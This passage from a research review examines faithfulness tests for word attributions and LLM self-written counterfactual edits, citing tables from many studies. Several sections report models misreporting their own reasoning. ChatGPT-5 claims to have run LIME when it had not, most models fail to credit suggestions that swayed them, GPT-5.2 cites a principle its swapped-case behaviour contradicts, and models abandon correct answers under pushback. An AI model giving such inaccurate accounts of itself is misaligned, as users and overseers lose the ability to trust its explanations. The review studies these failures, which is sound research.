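An editor makes this kind of cheating harder, because a fluent edit is harder to detect than a text with gaps. Cheating might still be possible, since a BERT model could usually tell Kaushik and colleagues' human-edited reviews from the originals.

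Another set of measures relies on a separate evaluator, which is trained on randomly masked texts to predict the label from the highlighted words alone. Despite this training, a method can game these measures too, by highlighting words that merely encode the classifier's prediction, such as a full stop for positive and a comma for negative. Hsia and colleagues reached the best possible scores with two simple schemes of this sort.

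Scores can also rise by accident. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed "soft" tests that set random parts of each word's embedding to zero instead of removing whole words. A word with a higher attribution score keeps more of its embedding in the sufficiency test and loses more in the comprehensiveness test.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the sufficiency version keeps 80% of the information with the first method and only 20% with the second. The first will probably look more faithful simply because its scores are larger.

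Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a shared target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

With this correction, every method keeps the same expected amount of information. No method then dominated on sufficiency for the Llama and Mistral models that Huang and Chan tested. Their own gradient-based method did well on comprehensiveness.

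### Testing the tests

Since the tests disagree, researchers need some way to compare them. Chan and colleagues proposed diagnosticity, which is the probability that a test prefers the more faithful of two explanations. For a test $F$ and explanations $u$ and $v$,

$$D(F) = P\bigl(F \text{ prefers } u \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v\bigr).$$

This seems circular, because nobody knows which explanation is more faithful. Chan and colleagues assume that scores from a real attribution method are very likely to be more faithful than random numbers. They prove that if this assumption is wrong for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most $\varepsilon$. They then created 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers:

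| Test | Diagnosticity: BERT | Diagnosticity: convolutional network | Average runs of the classifier per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5.0 |
| Does the probability rise as one adds words, least important first? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Do the scores correlate with the effects of deleting each word? | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| How few words must one delete to flip the prediction? | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
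| Does deleting the top word flip the prediction? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1.0 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are both accurate and take little compute. The last test does badly because deleting one word seldom flips the prediction, whichever explanation chose it. Most pairs therefore end in a tie, which counts as a failure. If diagnosticity is 8%, the other 92% of pairs include these ties as well as any pairs in which the random scores did better.

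Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test is a version of the second-worst test in this table that edits the text instead of deleting words. Editing removes one source of error that Chan and colleagues identified. If a classifier predicts "positive" for an empty text, deleting words from a positive review may never flip the prediction, but an editor can rewrite the review as a negative one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do not report their test's diagnosticity, so it is unknown whether editing makes the test more accurate.

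Even a test with high diagnosticity, which reliably distinguishes real scores from random ones, may rank two real methods in the wrong order. Two of the four methods that Chan and colleagues used, LIME and leave-one-out, calculate their scores by removing words, which may have improved the removal tests' results in the way that Pham and colleagues describe.

Zhao and Aletras used only attention and gradient-based methods, and they found diagnosticity of 0.39 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.35 for normalised sufficiency. Their soft tests scored higher, at 0.53 and 0.46, but still close to chance. Ties may again explain part of the gap between the two studies. Zhao and Aletras's formulas treat any rise in probability as no change, so two explanations can easily get the same score.

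In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to replace the assumption with cases where the faithful explanation is known. Their method, causal diagnosticity, alters facts that a language model has learned. Suppose one copy of a model is altered to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer but not of the second's.

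They applied this to seven tests of written explanations, on four tasks and two models. No test beat 0.50 in all eight cases. The most reliable test checks whether the answer stays the same when the model's reasoning is paraphrased, and it did significantly better than 0.50 in five cases. No test did so on the task with several reasoning steps.

Tests that give a continuous score did much better than those that give a yes or no. One test replaces the model's reasoning with filler and checks the effect on the answer. On simple facts, its diagnosticity was 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer flipped and 0.824 when it measured the change in probability. Again, ties account for much of the difference. This is a reason to distrust tests that count only flips, although these results concern written explanations, not word scores.

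The answers are also less certain than they seem, because altering a model's beliefs doesn't always work. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did for simple facts, but less than half the time for analogies. A test may therefore score low on analogies because of problems with the altered models rather than with the test itself.

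Smaller interventions are easier to verify. Xie and Al-Moubayed built their pairs of texts because a low faithfulness score could mean either bad attributions or a test that cannot detect good ones. They took sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and deleted that word, so the researcher knows in advance which way the output should move. A second sentiment word would have preserved some of the sentiment and made the expected change less certain.

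### Comparisons that hold up

The most dependable comparison is between an attribution method and random choice. In the retraining experiment by Pham and colleagues, deleting a random 10% of words left accuracy at 89.2%, far above the 74.6% and 76.2% that remained after deleting words chosen by the two attribution methods. The experiment could not reliably separate those two methods. For models that generate text, Nguyen found that word rankings beat random ones for 91% of outputs when the test deleted words and 78% when it added them back.

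With deletion, Basu and Chakraborty found that real attribution methods had win rates below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Six of these were above 47%, so they may be no worse than chance, but the lowest was 29.5%. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. A raw comprehensiveness score would not reveal such failures, because removing almost any words lowers the output somewhat.

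A result is also more credible if it holds for more than one way of changing the text. The attention scores of Qwen, one of the seven models, had a win rate on NLI of 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement. That is much stronger evidence than Llama's 86.4% with deletion alone.

By this standard, one part of Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's ranking holds up. For the fine-tuned classifier on SST-2 and IMDB, the gradient norm needed 11 to 15 points less masking than Kernel SHAP with each of the three editors, and the removal methods gave similar rankings. The gradient norm is therefore a good first choice for selecting which words an editor changes in that classifier's inputs.

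The result does not extend to attribution methods in general. Gradients did best in that experiment but accounted for most of the failures that Basu and Chakraborty found. Integrated gradients did no better than random choice for the fine-tuned Gemma, but had the highest soft validity of the ten methods when Zheng and Pamuksuz tested a transformer. Someone choosing a method for a new classifier would have to run the comparison on that classifier, with texts from the same task and random choice as a baseline.

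## Can a language model write reliable counterfactuals about its own classifications?

In most of the work so far, one program classifies the text and another explains the result. A large language model can do both by classifying a text and then, when asked, editing the text to change its own answer. The edit takes one extra prompt instead of a search, and the method works on models whose gradients are not public. But the edit is only useful if it changes the model's answer and is small enough to show what the answer depends on.

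### Testing the edit in a fresh conversation

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, introduced the test that later studies adapted. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model to classify a text.
2. Ask it for a minimal edit that would change its answer to a given class.
3. Start a new conversation, give the model only the edited text, and ask for a classification again.

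In their example, Llama 2 answers "no" when asked whether a candidate is a good fit for a senior software engineering job. Asked for an edit of at most five words that would make it answer "yes", it changes "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS". In a new conversation, it answers "yes" to the edited résumé, so the edit passes the check.

The new conversation matters because the old one contains the request for a "yes", and a chat model may repeat the requested answer simply because it appears there. Madsen and colleagues also discarded texts that the model had misclassified. If the model had called a favourable review negative and was then asked for a negative version, it could have passed the test by returning the review unchanged.

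One study tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four tasks. Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on film reviews, and Falcon did badly on every task. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, since a different prompt might have produced an edit that worked.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much the old conversation matters. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, with and without the earlier prompts and answers in view. The table shows how often the edit produced the intended answer for two of the models:

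| Task | Llama-3.3-70B: fresh | Llama-3.3-70B: same conversation | Mistral-Small-24B: fresh | Mistral-Small-24B: same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decisions about people | 90% | 77% | 84% | 90% |
| Income above $50,000 | 67% | 99% | 53% | 99% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88% | 71% | 82% | 100% |
| SST-2 | 94% | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| NLI | 87% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| School mathematics | 13% | 61% | 0% | 86% |

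Mistral's edits did better on every task when the earlier conversation was present, but Llama's did worse on four of the six, so the earlier conversation does not always push the answer towards the target. Only a fresh conversation measures how the model classifies the edited text alone.

The mathematics task shows how an edit can go wrong. In one problem, Ken puts jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. If the box starts at $w$ pounds, it ends at $2(3w+2)$, which is 16 pounds for the original $w = 2$. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was asked to edit the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the starting weight to 3, but the correct weight was 3.5. The answer to the edited problem is 22, and the model answered 26 when given that problem in a fresh conversation.

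### Edits that are too large or too small

We learn little from an edit that flips the model's answer if it changes almost everything in the input. With text, it is hard to judge whether an edit is minimal, because nobody knows which of the countless possible edits is the smallest one that works. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using small tables of data, which they converted into text for the model to read.

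The researchers used three tasks with two possible answers each. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and whether a patient had heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each feature had a fixed list of values, which gave 1,920, 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. The researchers ran every model on all of them, so they knew where each model's decision boundary was and, for each input, the nearest one that got the other answer.

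They measured the distance between two inputs as the average change per feature, with each change divided by that feature's range. For $p$ features,

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}, \qquad \text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M),$$

where $z$ is the original, $z'$ is the model's edit and $z_M$ is the nearest input that flips the answer. Suppose that a house has 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor, and that the model's answer would flip at 3,500 square feet. That change has a distance of 0.01. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.73 and the excess is 0.71.

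Mayne and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. One prompt asked only for an edit that would change the answer. The other asked for the smallest such edit and explained the distance formula. These are averages over the seven models, with the excess distance calculated only for edits that flipped the answer:

| Task | Prompt | Flip rate | Excess distance | Found a nearest flipping input |
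|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any edit | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest edit | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any edit | 96% | 0.36 | 0.0% |
| House prices | Smallest edit | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any edit | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest edit | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

When the prompt didn't ask for a small edit, the models' edits nearly always flipped their answers, but the edits were often extreme. When o3 had to make a cheap house expensive, it chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time. This edit would work for any sensible model of house prices, so it doesn't show where o3 separates cheap houses from expensive ones.

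When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually made one too small to change their classification. The highest flip rate was 67%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on income, and no model found a nearest flipping input more than 32% of the time on any task. The low average excess distances overstate how well the models did, because they count only edits that flipped the answer, and a tiny edit does that mainly when the original input is already close to the decision boundary.

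The trade-off persisted when the researchers reworded each prompt in 20 ways and when they used three other distance measures, but they ran these checks only on Llama 3.3 70B.

### Why the models miss the boundary

The edits may fail because the model's decision boundary moves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not enough to judge a self-explanation, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. To test whether the boundary moves, Mayne and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B on 50 rewordings of the income question. The answers changed only in a narrow region near the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed edits failed under all 50 wordings.

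Poor arithmetic does not explain the failures either, at least for the reasoning models. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek models were right at least 98% of the time. The other models scored between 58% and 72%.

The remaining explanation is that the models do not predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt to predict how the model itself would classify a candidate edit. The traces often described the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. A six-step prompt told the model to imagine seeing each candidate in a new conversation. This raised the model's flip rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3% and made the successful edits slightly larger. The predictions the model wrote in response were often wrong.

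Mayne and colleagues suggest that this is unsurprising, since standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation. Instead of relying on such predictions, a user can have a program run the model on each candidate counterfactual and keep the one closest to the original text that changes the answer, much as the validation step of Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer does for a separate classifier.

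### Larger models and higher flip rates

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report a more encouraging trend. They tested four Llama-3 models and six Qwen-2.5 models on film reviews and on a version of NLI with two answers. The basic prompt stated the current label and asked for minimal changes that would produce the other one. A second version kept the classification and the editing request in one conversation, but still classified the edited text separately. A third asked the model first to list the words that had caused its answer, and then to change only those. These are the flip rates for the first and third versions:

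| Model | Film reviews: basic | Film reviews: words first | NLI: basic | NLI: words first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 4% | 22% | 11% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 46% | 21% | 25% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 94% | 65% | 64% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 12% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 29% | 55% | 72% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 81% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 74% | 84% | 84% |
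| Qwen 32B | 92% | 82% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 83% | 94% | 92% |

Across both tasks and all three prompts, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the flip rate on average, but the gains shrank at larger sizes. Going from Llama 8B to 70B is slightly more than three doublings, which would add nearly 40 points at the average rate. With the basic prompt, it added 2.5 points on film reviews and 22 on NLI. Qwen gained almost nothing between 32B and 72B. The 12-point average therefore cannot be extrapolated to much larger models.

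In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results for the basic prompt and a fresh conversation, the larger model of each family had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons and lower validity in five. These figures don't support the paper's statement that smaller models write valid edits more often.

Listing the words first usually made the edits match human judgments of the evidence more closely. Kalyvas and colleagues measured the share of changes that fell inside passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and this prompt gave the highest share in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. For Qwen 32B on film reviews, the share rose from 43% to 60%, but the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%, so the edits changed the model's answer less often even though they matched the annotations more closely.

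Their conclusion that listing the words first makes the edits less faithful needs qualifying. Listing the words first gave a lower flip rate than the single-conversation prompt in 13 of 20 combinations, but a higher one than the basic prompt in 11. The clearest drop relative to the basic prompt was in the three largest Qwen models, whose flip rates fell on both tasks.

### Whether the studies conflict

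The two studies mostly measure different things. Kalyvas and colleagues consider an edit minimal if it stays close to the original text, while Mayne and colleagues require it to be close to the nearest input with a different answer. An edit that changes 20% of a review when 2% would have been enough can do well by the first standard because the text still looks similar, but it does badly by the second because it goes far past the point where the answer changes.

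The tasks also require different knowledge. To turn a bad review into a good one, a model can replace "dull" with "engaging", which would change the answer of any competent sentiment classifier. To find the area at which its own estimate of a house price passes $1.5 million, it needs a fact about itself that knowing English doesn't provide. The basic prompt in the later study refers only to "the classifier" and doesn't tell the model that it is that classifier, so a high flip rate there may reflect skill at editing rather than self-knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with reversed labels showed how large the gap between the two can be.

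The results on model size are also compatible. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance, but every model whose size they report has at least 27 billion parameters, the size at which performance begins to level off in the later study. Small models often fail because they can't write a suitable edit at all, while larger models can write one but have difficulty judging how small it can be.

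### When the same model writes both explanations

A language model can also write a feature attribution for its own answer. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's attribution and its counterfactual pick out the same parts of the input, as one might expect. They used entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records, such as those for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 camera, describe the same thing.

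They asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B for an answer, an attribution and a counterfactual, on ten datasets and with three kinds of prompt. They measured agreement as the share of the total attribution score that belonged to the parts the counterfactual changed:

| Model and level | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Ten worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5, whole fields | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
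| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole fields | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, whole fields | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT-5, single words | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, single words | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, single words | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

ChatGPT-5 was the most self-consistent for whole fields, such as the model name or the price, although the accompanying text describes Claude as the most consistent. For single words, agreement was low for every language model, and at most 5% of the words that the counterfactuals changed were among the highest-scoring words.

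Low agreement does not show that either explanation is wrong, because a word can support an answer without being the one an edit needs to change. High agreement can also be misleading, because an edit that changes every field automatically gets the entire score.

Rerunning the models on the edited records tests the counterfactuals more directly. When the models edited whole fields, between 63% and 81% of their counterfactuals changed the answer. CERTA, a search method that copies values from other records and reruns the model until its answer flips, succeeded every time.

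Teofili and colleagues also asked each model how it had calculated its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME and gave the formula for the weights, but in several replies it described the numbers as illustrative placeholders. LIME requires running the classifier on many altered inputs, which none of the models had done. Claude described a rule of thumb that compared the fields of the two records, and Llama described different methods for different records.

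The self-written attributions were still useful for deciding where to search. The researchers took the parts of the input that most often scored near the top across the three prompts, and let a search method change only those. The resulting explanations were about as reliable as those from a full search, and took up to ten times less computation.

Showing a model its own counterfactuals can also slightly improve its attributions. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, showed GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B their own successful edits before asking for the most important words. They then masked those words and had the same model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 69% with one word masked per SST-2 sentence, and from 44% to 46% with three words masked in each of the much longer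 IMDB reviews. Each rate comes from only 100 texts.

### Training a model to report what changed its answer

Because ordinary training does not reward accurate reports about a model's own behaviour, researchers have tried adding such a reward or teaching the reports directly. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) taught a model to make these reports for questions that come with outside information, such as a user's suggested answer. The model has to end its reply with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none".

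A counterfactual test determines the correct line. The researchers remove the suggestion and sample four new answers. They count the suggestion as influential if the model originally gave the suggested answer but gives it at most once without the suggestion. They count it as not influential if the original answer differed from the suggestion, or if at least three of the new answers match the suggestion. They leave out the remaining cases.

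A report can be wrong by omitting an influential suggestion or by crediting one that made no difference. Balanced accuracy gives influential and non-influential suggestions equal weight, so a model that always or never credits the user's suggestion scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited at most 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others, while GPT-5 mini credited 71% and 65%, respectively.

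For training, Zhou and colleagues kept each model's own reasoning and answer and replaced only the last line with the one the test supported. The table gives balanced accuracy on the largest set of test questions, before and after training. The right-hand column covers only answers that agreed with the suggestion. This subset is harder because a model can do well on the full set just by crediting the user whenever its answer matches the suggestion.

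| Model | All answers | Answers that agreed with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.69 → 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.55 → 0.69 |

On a smaller test set, four trained models scored between 0.85 and 0.90, but Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50 when trained on shuffled labels. The gain therefore came from the counterfactual labels, not from practice in writing the line. Training the model instead to mention the influence in its reasoning raised accuracy in the reasoning to 0.74, but accuracy in the final line stayed at 0.50.

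The skill transferred only partly to new kinds of information. After training on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers, Qwen3-8B also improved on answers hidden in a question's metadata (0.51 to 0.75), but barely improved on notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63). When it trained on user suggestions alone, its accuracy on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit only users.

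Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained models can introspect. A model might learn, for example, that it tends to rely on suggestions when a question is obscure, but an outsider could learn that too. Karvonen and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained Llama to predict Qwen's behaviour and it did so as accurately as Qwen itself. It remains to be tested whether a model trained in this way would write better counterfactual edits, since the training has it practise naming a source rather than locating a boundary.

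### Evidence from newer models

The results on the trade-off between flip rate and size come from models released by April 2025. Two studies of newer models tested self-knowledge in other ways, and their results support different conclusions.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models and variants, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. One measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each of several school and university subjects. Predictions made from a description of the situation had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but they did as well (0.28) when the prompt asked about capable AI agents in general. Other models' predictions about themselves matched the target model's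 behaviour better still (0.35). The frontier models' predictions about themselves were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explain answers they had given about patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Other language models made 11% to 37% fewer errors in predicting the explaining model's answer to a similar case when they read its explanation. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, which suggests that the explaining model had some information that other models lacked.

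The two findings can both be true, because a model's explanation of one answer may carry information about that answer even if the model can't predict its own behaviour across many situations. Even the explanations were sometimes badly wrong. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve when swerving would save four men but kill four women, and it cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

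### What a tested edit proves

The model's classification of the edited text in a fresh conversation is a fact about its behaviour, regardless of how the edit was produced. In the résumé example, switching only the degree from biology to computer science changed the recommendation.

This does not prove that the biology degree fully explains the first answer, because five more years of experience might also have produced a "yes". The edit also replaced "Bachelor" with "BSc", and only a further test can show whether that mattered. Repeating the test with the question worded differently would show how much the result depends on the prompt.

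A successful edit also does not show that the model used knowledge of its own decision process to write it. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model that imitates people well at both classifying and editing would pass the test without any representation of itself. Whether the prompt asked how "you" or "a human" would classify the text made little difference to their results, which is consistent with the edits coming from general knowledge of the task.

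An edit that fails the test shows that the model was wrong about its own behaviour in that case. It can also expose an error in the classification. In the problem about Ken's box, the model missed its target of 25, and running the edit also showed that it could not solve the problem it had written.
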